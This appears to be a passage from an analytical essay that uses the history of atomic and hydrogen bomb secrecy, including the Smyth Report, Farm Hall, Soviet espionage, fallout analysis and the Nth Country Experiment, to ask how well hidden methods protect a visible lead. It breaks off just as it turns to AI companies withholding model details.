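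| **Congress** | Seven leaders in February and June 1944, with a few more members by May 1945; the rest on 6 August 1945 | The briefed leaders had a general account; the rest had nothing | Almost nothing before the Smyth Report of August 1945 |
| **American public** | Rumours near the sites and in Washington; officially on 6 August 1945 | Nothing before Hiroshima | Published physics up to mid-1940, then the outline in the Smyth Report |

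## The bomb known and its methods withheld, 1945–1949

On 6 August 1945 President Truman revealed that the United States had built an atomic bomb. He put its power at more than 20,000 tons of TNT and disclosed the project's cost, the size of its workforce and the location of its main plants, but said the government did not intend to reveal the technical processes. In July 1946 American forces exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in front of foreign observers, some of them Soviet. That summer Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the government from sharing the methods even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to develop them.

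The four years after Hiroshima are the best historical test of whether a project can reveal its capability level and still protect its methods. The test is imperfect because Soviet spies had copied some of the most important methods before the bombing.

### What ten German physicists made of the news

Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could work, which had been uncertain even inside the Manhattan Project until about 1943. Michael Gordin pointed out at the Carnegie Council (2010) that Soviet physicists began their main effort knowing that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they began theirs. But Soviet physicists also had spies' reports, so their progress is poor evidence of how much the news alone helped. The ten Germans interned at Farm Hall had no such reports.

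*Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, begins with the physicists' disbelief. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, had thought a bomb was twenty years away. Weizsäcker doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium. He reasoned that if it did, and the Allies knew the job was easy, they would expect the Germans to find out soon how to do it.

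At nine o'clock the BBC broadcast the official announcement, and the group began at once to discuss how the Americans had separated uranium-235. Paul Harteck, a physical chemist, suggested either a photochemical process or enormous numbers of mass spectrographs, which sort ions with a magnetic field. Karl Wirtz suggested diffusion. The photochemical guess was wrong, but electromagnetic separation and gaseous diffusion were the two largest processes at Oak Ridge. Harteck supposed that one machine might make a milligram a day and that the Americans could have used a hundred thousand of them. Such a plant would make 100 grams a day and would have needed about 500 days to produce the roughly 50 kilograms of uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb. Heisenberg found Harteck's suggestion plausible because of the size of the workforce. The Germans had known about these techniques for years, but only now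 learned that somebody had thought it worthwhile to use them on such a scale.

They were also badly wrong about American reactors. Hahn concluded that the Americans had made an explosive before they had made an "engine", the group's word for a reactor. But Fermi's team had run a reactor in Chicago in December 1942, and the reactors at Hanford had produced the plutonium for the bomb that fell on Nagasaki three days after this conversation. Heisenberg told Hahn that the whole thing was the method of separating isotopes. Weizsäcker had worked on new elements as nuclear fuel early in the war, but nobody in the published extracts from that evening suggests that the Americans had used such an element.

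Heisenberg's first figure for the critical mass was also badly wrong. He told Hahn that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, and Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, explain how he got that figure. For a large explosion, the number of neutrons has to double about 80 times. If a neutron moves six centimetres between collisions, each time in a random direction, then after 80 steps it will typically be 6 × √80, or about 54 centimetres, from where it started. Heisenberg used that distance as the radius of the bomb, and a uranium sphere of that size weighs about 12.5 tonnes. But a bomb can lose many of its neutrons and still explode, as long as each generation is larger than the last. In a lecture to his colleagues on 14 August, Heisenberg did a proper calculation and got a radius of 6.2 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 19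 kilograms, which is the right order of magnitude.

Historians disagree about what happened in those eight days. Paul Lawrence Rose thinks that Heisenberg had misunderstood critical mass throughout the war and corrected himself after Hiroshima. Meyer and Schwarz answer that Heisenberg's report to the German army in 1939–40 already contained the physics he needed, and that he gave Hahn a simplified picture because Hahn was a chemist. Klaus Gottstein, a physicist in Munich, believes that Heisenberg had refrained from working out a precise value for the critical mass during the war. In all three accounts, he did the calculation properly only once he knew that a bomb existed. By then he also had a week of newspaper reports, so he probably got further in the lecture than a physicist could have with the announcement alone.

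### The rule behind the Smyth Report

On 11 August the government gave the press the Smyth Report, which contained far more than the Germans had worked out. Some officials favored its release because they thought citizens of a democracy ought to know about so important a matter, and many expected the Soviet Union to get most of the information anyway. Groves mainly wanted to control what was disclosed. Tens of thousands of people were about to leave the project, journalists were questioning them, and he feared a series of leaks that might end in Congress. A single official account would show everyone what they could discuss. In his foreword he threatened anyone who disclosed more with the Espionage Act. He also wanted the report to name many of the participants, since people who had received credit would have less reason to talk.

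Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worked from a written rule. An item had to help readers understand the project or be of real use to American scientists. It also had to be harmless in at least one of these ways:

- competent scientists already knew it;
- they could deduce it from what they knew, together with the fact that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on the production of bombs;
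- a group of fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Smyth and Tolman assumed that the bomb's success would soon be public. Under the test of what scientists could deduce, they treated any methods that a good physicist could infer from that success as no longer secret.

The rule allowed the report to include most of the nuclear physics and the general history of the production plants, but excluded the metallurgy of plutonium, much of the chemistry and nearly all the work on the bomb itself. The report mentioned the gun method but not implosion. Groves thought metallurgy and chemistry could safely stay secret because an ordinary scientist did not have the materials to rediscover them. He was an engineer and thought the engineering was the hard part of building a bomb.

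### Groves and his critics

James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, at first could not understand why anyone would publish such a document. Groves and Conant persuaded him that it would help to protect the essential facts. Szilard complained that the report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel" (quoted in Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*, a symposium on Gordin's book about the American monopoly). Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called it a serious breach of security in 1947. The French nuclear chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt thought it invaluable to any country starting atomic work, because nothing helps a large research programme more than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. But he thought publishing it had been wise, because complete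 silence would have led to worse leaks.

The critics had found a weakness in the rule, which applied to each fact separately and depended on the effort needed to discover it. If the report contained forty facts that would each have taken fifteen people a year to discover, every one would pass, yet together they would save a rival 600 person-years of work. The rule also did not account for the effort a rival could waste on methods that failed. The Americans had paid for several methods at once because they could not tell which would work, and a reader of the report could see which ones had.

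An outline can also mislead. The report correctly stated that the Americans had dropped the gas centrifuge, which later became the standard way to enrich uranium.

Gordin sides with the critics, mainly because of how the Soviet Union used the report. A state publisher for railway literature issued about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation in January 1946. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes him as saying that Soviet staff used it as a guide to isotope separation, a checklist of problems to solve and "a primer in nuclear engineering" for thousands of new workers. Stolen documents could not serve this purpose because Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet project, let only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies see them, and each reader had to sign a promise not to share the contents. Many Soviet physicists did not learn how much their country had stolen until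 the late 1980s. Gordin told a Carnegie Council audience that published sources contained most of what the project needed, such as how many plants to build and in what order the processes ran.

The translators also noticed that a sentence had been deleted from the report. The first printing said that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Some fission products absorb neutrons, and as they build up they can stop the chain reaction. The Princeton University Press edition, published a month later, omitted the sentence about poisoning. The Russian translation followed the Princeton edition but restored the sentence. The deletion had drawn attention to the problem, and the British edition of 1945 contained the sentence anyway.

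It is hard to say how much time the report saved. Barton Bernstein, a contributor to the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, thinks its effect on the Soviet schedule is still unclear because so many Soviet records remain closed. The Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel says that other countries found it useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. In Groves's partial defence, the report left out implosion, which was among the most valuable secrets for the Soviet Union to steal. His rule kept that secret from the report's readers, but spies had already passed it on.

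### Stalin's decision

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin issued an edict that placed the whole Soviet bomb effort under a nine-member Special Committee led by Beria (translation published by the Wilson Center). Gordin says that the Soviet effort started three times, in 1940, 1943 and 1945, and that only the last start was serious.

Stalin had learned little in those two weeks that his spies had not already told him, and the implosion design was already in Moscow. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history *Stalin and the Bomb*, thinks that espionage would have helped even more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war. They acted decisively only after the destruction of two cities had shown publicly that the bomb worked. Hiroshima may not have been the only cause, since the end of the war also freed people and money for the project. Holloway believes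 that Stalin would have wanted a bomb no matter how the Americans had told him about theirs.

The demonstration also gave Soviet scientists a reason to work on the bomb. Gordin found almost no moral hesitation in their later memoirs and letters. They thought the Americans had already settled whether anyone should build such a weapon, and had then used it against a country that could not reply in kind. They believed a Soviet bomb would prevent that from happening to them. Neither this motive nor Stalin's decision depended on knowing American methods, so protecting the methods more strictly could not have removed either one.

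### How much time the spies saved

The stolen material helped the Soviet Union build its bomb. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-240, whose nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these neutrons start the chain reaction before the two pieces have come fully together, and the bomb fizzles. Fuchs and Hall told the Soviet Union that a plutonium bomb therefore had to use implosion. Gordin thinks this was the crucial piece of stolen information, though he describes it as a basic idea without scales or formulas. Holloway calls the first Soviet bomb a copy of the American one. Von Hippel adds that the Soviet designers tested the Nagasaki design before their own because they feared the penalty for failure.

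Holloway cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one, which would mean that espionage saved two or three years. Gordin thinks it is an open question whether espionage saved any time. The spies' documents were in English, incomplete and often out of date. Beria suspected a deception and had separate laboratories check the material repeatedly. He also kept a group of German scientists working as a backup, who had almost no contact with the Soviet teams. Even if this checking used up the time gained, Gordin says, the Soviets "surely saved much uncertainty".

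GAA, in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, sides cautiously with Holloway because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. This is a reasonable presumption, but the Soviet Union also needed enough fissile material before it could explode a bomb. Gordin regards uranium as the bottleneck. The first Soviet reactor for making plutonium started up only in June 1948, and the test in August 1949 used the only bomb the country had. If enough material could not have been ready before mid-1949, the stolen design saved only the time that Soviet designers working alone would have needed beyond that date. Espionage may also have helped the Soviet Union get the material sooner, because it encouraged the country to rely on plutonium, for which its poor ore was good enough.

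Holloway's dates are the most useful for judging how well secret methods protect a visible lead. They suggest that without the spies, the American monopoly would have lasted six or seven years instead of four. The Soviet Union would still have had the Smyth Report and known that a bomb was possible.

Even a short delay to the Soviet bomb could have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed to it in 1950. GAA argues that he changed his mind partly because he expected the bomb to deter the United States.

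### American guesses about the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union hid both its methods and how far its bomb program had advanced, so American officials, who had announced their own capability, did not know how long their lead would last. They had no spies in the Soviet Union. Truman abolished the wartime intelligence agency in September 1945. In 1946 a Central Intelligence Group began to coordinate intelligence from the Army, the Navy and the State Department, but the CIA was not founded until September 1947 and at first could not process all the information it received.

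Forecasters had two precedents, according to Gordin. The Americans had built a bomb in three and a half years, and the Germans had never built one. To place the Soviet Union between them, a forecaster needed to know how hard the engineering was, how good Soviet scientists were, when work had started, how much uranium the Soviets had and how much information they had stolen. Even a forecaster who correctly believed that a bomb took about five years would have predicted 1945, 1948 or 1950, depending on which of the three Soviet starting dates he used.

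Where people lacked information about the Soviet program, they relied on their own experience. Physicists who had met Soviet colleagues such as Lev Landau expected a Soviet bomb within about five years. Heisenberg reasoned similarly at Farm Hall on the night of Hiroshima, saying that Landau and others like him could build one too. Officers who had dealt with the Red Army thought the Soviet Union was backward and expected a bomb to take much longer.

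Groves defended his forecast of twenty years by citing the general difficulty of the work, but he had a better reason. He had bought control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he could not mention it because the purchases were classified. His opponents therefore had no chance to ask whether the Soviet Union might find uranium of its own, which it did, so secrecy about American methods made it harder for Americans to estimate Soviet capability.

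| Forecaster | Forecast | Date implied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving Langmuir, Nobel laureate in chemistry, autumn 1945 | Two and a half years | Spring 1948 | About a year and a half too early |
| Groves, autumn 1945 | Most likely 20 years | 1965 | About 16 years too late |
| CIA, 1948 and 1949, earliest possible date | Mid-1950 | Mid-1950 | About a year too late |
| CIA, 1948 and 1949, most probable date | Mid-1953 | Mid-1953 | About four years too late |

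The CIA figures come from the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. It notes that the agency's analysts were so occupied with Soviet intentions in general that the bomb became a marginal part of their work. By 1949 most American estimates of how long the monopoly would last were between five and ten years. In his reply to the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, Gordin says the estimates had converged because officials needed a number to plan with, not because anyone had learned more. The United States could rely on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army if the monopoly was going to last, but otherwise it needed to rebuild its conventional forces, which would cost far more.

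### The August 1949 test

The Soviet Union exploded its bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. On 3 September an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska picked up unusual radioactivity on its filter papers. The Air Force sent more planes, and naval scientists analysed rainwater. On 9 September the CIA's director told Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, in a report that Foreign Policy has published. A panel that included Bush and Oppenheimer reviewed the evidence on 19 September and agreed that the radioactivity came from an atomic bomb.

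Radioactive dust can also show when a bomb went off. An explosion creates many fission products at the same moment, and each decays at a known rate. If one has a half-life of ten days and another lasts for years, the ratio of the first to the second halves about every ten days. A chemist who measures the ratio can calculate the date. The Air Force placed the explosion between 26 and 29 August.

The detection was partly luck. According to a history held by the National Security Archive, the monitoring organisation was operating two years before the earliest date anyone expected a Soviet test. Officials such as Strauss had pressed for it because they feared an atomic Pearl Harbor. Planned seismic and acoustic networks were not yet ready. If the government had matched its preparations to its forecasts, it might have missed the explosion. According to Gordin, in September, when the radioactive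 samples were already in American laboratories, the CIA still gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb.

Truman was reluctant to believe the news of the Soviet test and hesitated to publish it. But if Moscow announced the test first, Washington would appear to have missed it. On 23 September Truman (1949), in *Atomic Explosion Occurs in the U.S.S.R*, told Americans that they were entitled to know of developments in atomic energy as far as national security allowed. He spoke of an explosion and avoided the word "bomb". The announcement shocked Soviet leaders, according to the History News Network, because they had not known that the United States could detect a test. Gordin thinks that they had never planned to announce the test. They played down the news and did not officially confirm it until 1951. In September 1949 they also had a practical reason for silence, since the test had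 destroyed their only bomb.

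## What a visible capability tells rivals about the methods behind it

The Soviet nuclear test of August 1949 revealed part of the Soviet government's methods as well as its capability level, though the government had meant to keep both secret. Americans who analysed dust from the test learned the date of the explosion. Vannevar Bush, who headed the panel that reviewed the findings, testified in 1954 that the debris also held evidence of "the type of bomb, and the way in which it was made" (quoted in Hirsch and Mathews 1990, *The H-Bomb*).

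Rivals can learn about methods from a capability through four channels:

- Proof of feasibility: they learn that at least one method works.
- Narrowing of the routes: the size, cost or timing of the achievement rules out some of the methods they were considering.
- Physical traces: the technology leaves something behind that they can measure, such as fallout.
- Examination of the product: they get hold of a working example and take it apart.

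An announcement that rivals believe is enough to show them that a technology is feasible, and it may also narrow the range of methods they need to consider. To learn from traces or products, rivals need some physical contact with the technology. A project can therefore sometimes show its capability level while withholding the traces and products, for instance by testing bombs underground.

### A search among ten routes

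Suppose that a rival knows of ten possible routes to a technology. Trying a route costs 1 unit, and having the technology is worth 20. The rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that exactly one route works and a 70 per cent chance that none does. It considers the routes equally likely to work, so each has a 3 per cent chance. The first trial has an expected return of 0.03 × 20, or 0.6, which is less than its cost. Each failure slightly improves the odds of the remaining routes, but even after nine failures, the last route has only a 0.03/0.73 chance of working, about 4 per cent, and an expected return of 0.82. Since no trial is worth its cost at any stage, the rival never starts.

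Then the leader demonstrates the technology. If the leader's route is on the rival's list, the rival now knows that one of the ten routes works. It is equally likely to find that route on any trial from the first to the tenth, so it needs (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5 trials on average. Its expected cost is 5.5 for something worth 20, a gain of 14.5. If the demonstration also rules out five of the routes, the expected cost falls to 3 and the gain rises to 17.

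Here, learning that the capability is feasible is worth far more to the rival than learning which routes to rule out, but only because the rival was so doubtful. Let p be the rival's original estimate of the chance that one of the routes works. A full search costs 5.5 on average if a route works and 10 if none does, so it is worthwhile when 20p > 5.5p + 10(1 − p), or when p is above about 0.41. A rival more confident than that would have started searching without a demonstration. If it was already certain of success, the demonstration helps only by eliminating routes.

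The demonstration also gives rivals more reason to hurry. If each trial takes a year, trying the ten routes one after another until one works takes 5.5 years on average. Trying them all at once takes one year and costs 10. Before the demonstration, the expected return on that 10 was only 6, but afterwards the return is a certain 20. The Manhattan Project pursued several routes at once without knowing that any of them would lead to a bomb. A follower can do the same with much less risk of wasting all its money.

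In practice, rivals do not have a complete list of equally promising methods, and they often have to guess which ones a demonstration has ruled out. The German physicists at Farm Hall did this with mixed success.

### Five hydrogen bombs

The hydrogen bomb is a better test of these channels than the atomic bomb, because Soviet spies had much less of value to steal. It uses a fission bomb to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The first American test, code-named Mike, took place in the Pacific in November 1952 and had a yield of about 10 megatons, the energy of 10 million tons of TNT. The design relied on an idea that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out at Los Alamos in early 1951, and the American government kept it secret for decades. Four other states later tested bombs of the same general kind.

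| State | First fission bomb test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between the two | Years after Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

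The table leaves out a Soviet bomb of August 1953 that got part of its energy from fusion but was far less powerful than Mike, and a British attempt in May 1957 that fell short. The Soviet bomb of November 1955 was the country's first in the megaton range. According to *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014), the bomb's designers meant it to yield 3 megatons but set it off at half strength.

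Three of the four followers got from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, as one would expect if it helps to know that something is possible. But France took more than a year longer than the United States, while China took only 32 months. Both had known since 1952 that a hydrogen bomb could work, so that knowledge cannot explain the difference between them. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, called the Chinese success "a puzzle to which I have no solution". The interval is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a government can begin work on a hydrogen bomb before its first fission test, or put the work off.

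Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought it "very probable" that the Soviet Union would have taken much longer if the United States had not tested Mike. He thought Soviet designers had learned from the test that there was a much better way to build a hydrogen bomb than their own, and he suspected they had also learned something from the fallout.

### What the fallout could have told Soviet scientists

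Hirsch and Mathews reject the popular American account that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the secret of the hydrogen bomb. They rely mainly on a top secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952, which the government partly declassified at their request. Fuchs attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946 and left the laboratory that June. By the end of 1950, calculations had shown that every important point of the 1946 programme was wrong. Bethe wrote that if the Soviet Union had followed what Fuchs knew, it must have met "the same failure". He also thought that the successful American design had come from a series of accidents, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if a Soviet project had independently taken the same course.

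Hirsch and Mathews therefore proposed that the idea could instead have travelled through the debris from Mike. During such an explosion, heavy nuclei absorb neutrons and turn into isotopes that hardly occur in nature. The proportions of these isotopes depend on the conditions inside the bomb, so a good laboratory can infer those conditions from the fallout. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in material from Mike and published the results in open journals. When Hirsch and Mathews asked Bethe whether the debris could have given Soviet scientists the central idea, he said that it definitely could. He also thought they would have needed about three years to interpret it and build a bomb, but he said he could not prove that this had happened.

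Other weapons scientists disagreed. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* reports that Carson Mark, Bethe's successor at Los Alamos, doubted that anyone could deduce how Mike worked from its debris. Teller and others thought that Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, was clever enough to have invented the bomb himself. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (De Geer 1991) argues that the evidence Hirsch and Mathews cite would not have been enough by itself, but that an analyst who combined it with a further clue could have found the answer more easily. The paper supports this with measurements from a 1976 Chinese test, so it remains uncertain what a Soviet laboratory could have detected in 1952.

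The Soviet designers' accounts also count against the fallout theory. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected samples within days of the Mike test, but that a chemist poured the concentrate down the drain by mistake. Yuli Khariton, the scientific director of the Soviet weapons laboratory, said that Soviet fallout research was too poorly organised at the time to produce useful results, and that even a good analysis would not have revealed how the Americans had built the device. *Soviet scientists speak out* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993), a lecture he gave with Yuri Smirnov, disputes what Western authors had written about the Soviet hydrogen bomb. These men naturally wanted credit for their work, but the dates support them. Nine months after Mike, the Soviet Union was still testing a different and weaker design, and its physicists had the decisive ideas only in late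 1953 and early 1954.

Soviet physicists may have learned more from the size of the American explosions than from the fallout. They had calculated that the design they tested in 1953 could yield about one megaton at most. In March 1954 an American test yielded 15 megatons and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, causing an international incident. Sakharov wrote that this yield convinced him that the American design was much better than the Soviet one, and he went on to consider how the Americans must have done it. If his memory was accurate, the yield alone was enough for him to rule out the Soviet design as the American one, without any chemical analysis of the fallout.

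Theft is still a possible explanation. In a 2009 book, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman argued that a spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviets the secret of the H-bomb. Historians found their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009).

There is better evidence that fallout helped Britain. Bethe said that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from the debris of the Soviet test of November 1955. The United States collected debris from Soviet tests and gave some to Britain to learn what British scientists would conclude from it. Britain had a hydrogen bomb two years after the 1955 test. Bethe was recalling a conversation from almost thirty years earlier, so his account is not conclusive, but unlike the claim about the Soviet Union, it rests on what the people who used the debris reportedly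 said. If it is true, the United States helped Britain find an idea that American officials were not yet willing to explain. The two governments agreed to exchange weapon designs in 1958, after Britain had succeeded.

France received no such debris. Bethe attributed its slow progress partly to the early French practice of collecting fallout on the ground, which gave poorer results than the American method of collecting it from the air. Physical traces are most useful to a rival that already has good instruments and specialists, which the Soviet Union seems to have lacked in 1952.

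Some American officials had foreseen the problem. Bush urged the Secretary of State to postpone the Mike test, and Oppenheimer later said that he and his fellow advisers had expected the Soviets to learn a lot from it. Their opponents could have replied that without a test the United States would not have known whether the bomb worked. By 1963, the two countries had been collecting each other's fallout for years. The treaty signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, which made it much harder to learn from debris. Teller had opposed the treaty and regretted not telling the Senate that atmospheric tests were a rich source of information about Soviet progress.

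### The *Progressive* case

In 1978 *The Progressive*, an American political monthly, commissioned the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he read encyclopedias and other public sources, toured weapons plants with official permission, and interviewed people who worked there. From these sources he pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that citizens could understand and debate the subject.

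The magazine had sent a draft to a graduate student, who showed it to George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For years Rathjens had challenged his students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. He sent the draft to the Department of Energy, which asked a federal court to stop publication. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren said he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, and barred the magazine from printing the article.

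The lawsuit itself revealed something about the bomb. Before it, Morland's article was an amateur's guess, and a foreign government had little reason to prefer it to other guesses. Scientists at the Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's court papers had in effect confirmed that Morland's account was substantially correct. In the earlier example, someone with ten equally plausible designs would expect to test 5.5 of them to find the right one. If the government sues over one of the ten, and the reader takes this as proof that it is right, the expected number falls to one. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had already set up a competition that relied on the same kind of confirmation. Entrants designed a hydrogen bomb, and the first to have a design classified by the Department of Energy would win.

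The government also discovered that two detailed reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because someone had declassified them by mistake. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which Hansen set out his own ideas about the bomb. The government then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. A month later Morland corrected part of it, using information he had gathered during the case.

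Morland's success is weak evidence about how easily a rival could build the bomb. He knew that the hydrogen bomb worked and could question people who had worked on it, but nobody built anything from his account. All five states in the table already had hydrogen bombs. The case does show how hard it is for a government to protect a method that outsiders are already guessing at, because objecting shows everyone which guess to take seriously and staying silent lets the guess circulate.

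### The copied bomber

The Soviet copy of an American bomber is one of the clearest cases of a rival learning from a product. In 1944 three Boeing B-29s landed in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan and Japanese-held Manchuria. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to copy the B-29. Its engineers dismantled one aircraft, used another for flight tests and kept the third intact for reference. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built about 850 of them. In 1951 a Tu-4 made the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb.

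Soviet engineers could measure every part of the B-29, but they still had to work out how to make each one. American mills rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills used metric sizes. A sheet one-sixteenth of an inch thick is 1.59 millimetres, so using the nearest metric size made the part either weaker or heavier. Across a whole aircraft, these differences could ruin its performance, so the engineers had to recalculate many parts. They also used Soviet engines and guns, and Soviet factories had to develop materials and components they had never made before.

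Tupolev's copy of the B-29, the Tu-4, took about two years to get into the air, roughly as long as the original. Boeing received its order for prototypes in the summer of 1940, and the first B-29 flew in September 1942. The comparison is a little unfair to Tupolev, because the first Tu-4 was already a production aircraft, while the first B-29 was an experimental one with dangerous engines. But it suggests that the captured bombers reduced the risk of failure more than they saved time. Tupolev's engineers already knew that a bomber of that size would fly and that its systems would work together. They could follow one design instead of trying several, though they still needed the time and resources to build it. A rival that trains an AI model on another model's outputs also learns from a product, but it does not have to manufacture a physical copy.

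### Three physicists and the open literature

The United States once tested how far a newcomer could get toward the bomb using public sources and the knowledge that it was feasible. In 1964, after France had become the fourth country to get the bomb, officials worried about how many more would follow. They called the next one "the Nth country". Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* quotes the project's papers on the aim of the experiment, which was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified sources alone.

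The Livermore laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use unclassified publications and get help with calculations from the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. A committee of weapons experts could communicate with them only in writing, because the organisers feared that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might tell the physicists whether they were on the right track.

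The physicists chose a plutonium implosion bomb over the simpler gun type because they thought it had more potential for further weapons development and found the problem more interesting. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might have preferred quick results. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in late 1966, after about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test", in which experts assessed the design without building it. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials before anyone told them whether they had succeeded. According to Dobson, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its yield would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's.

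The physicists named two advantages they had over the wartime staff of Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb could be built, and they could read twenty years of publications on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. The experiment cannot show how much each advantage helped, because no other team worked without one of them. A team that did not know a bomb was possible would also have been hard to assemble in 1964, because physicists knew about Hiroshima.

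The documents published by the National Security Archive show other limits. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory's selection had put these three in the top quarter of new American doctorates. They also had access to some of the best computers in the country. The government has blacked out most of the design and the conclusions, so outsiders cannot check the experts' judgement. The physicists thought their bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

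They also designed only the bomb. An appendix to their report estimated that the imaginary country would need a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. This was the largest part of the expense. If a design takes three person-years and the material takes hundreds of people for years, a government that keeps the design secret protects only a small part of the work.

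### Skill and industrial capacity

Many writers on nuclear weapons think that rivals learn much less from a demonstration than these cases suggest. One reason is that rivals cannot simply copy tacit knowledge from documents. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If governments stopped designing them and the last designers retired without training successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. Documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

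Their evidence comes from the history of weapons programmes and from designers' recollections. In a shorter account in The Independent, they describe how the Manhattan Project's physicists expected that producing the fissile material would be hard but turning it into a bomb would not. Eugene Wigner, later a Nobel laureate, advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

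The Nth Country Experiment is good evidence that a rival can work out a bomb design, but very weak evidence that it can build the bomb quickly. Three newcomers produced a credible design without ever discussing the work with a weapons designer. But they did not have to make anything, and the staff of Los Alamos had met many of their difficulties in making things. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

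The other reason is industrial capacity. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis writes that besides the will to have a bomb, a state needs fissile material, processing plants, specialists in several fields, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Britain had tacit knowledge as well as proof of feasibility, because several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Yet it decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one only in October 1952, which was longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. It had far less money and had to build its own reactors to make plutonium.

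In the example of the ten routes, a rival with less skill and industry has a higher cost per trial. Once the rival knows that one of the ten works, the search is worthwhile if each trial costs less than 20/5.5, or about 3.6. If the rival can rule out half of the routes, that limit rises to about 6.7. If it lacks the people and plants it needs, so that each trial costs 8, it will not start in either case, and the leader loses little by showing what it can do. A visible capability is most useful to rivals that can already run trials cheaply. The Soviet Union in 1945 had good physicists and a government willing to spend almost anything, while most of the countries that learned of Hiroshima could do nothing with the news.

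France is the strongest counterexample to the view that the main secret of a weapon is that it can be built. It had reactors, excellent physicists and, from 1960, its own fission bomb, but it took another eight and a half years to build a hydrogen bomb. This was partly because France was also building a force of fission weapons and the aircraft to carry them, but its physicists also lacked the central idea for a long time. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the programme, later wrote that his colleague Michel Carayol proposed the right approach in the spring of 1967. The proposal won little support until that autumn, when information from a British official indicated that it was correct. France exploded its first hydrogen bomb less than a year later.

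## How long AI methods stay secret once a model is public

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on its language model GPT-3 that gave the number of weights, 175 billion, and listed the sources of the training text. In March 2023 its report on GPT-4 gave scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks but omitted the model's size, data, computing power and training method, citing competition and safety. Two months later Google withheld the size and architecture of its PaLM 2 model, though it had described the first PaLM in detail. Both companies kept publishing scores, which help sell models.

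### What developers still publish

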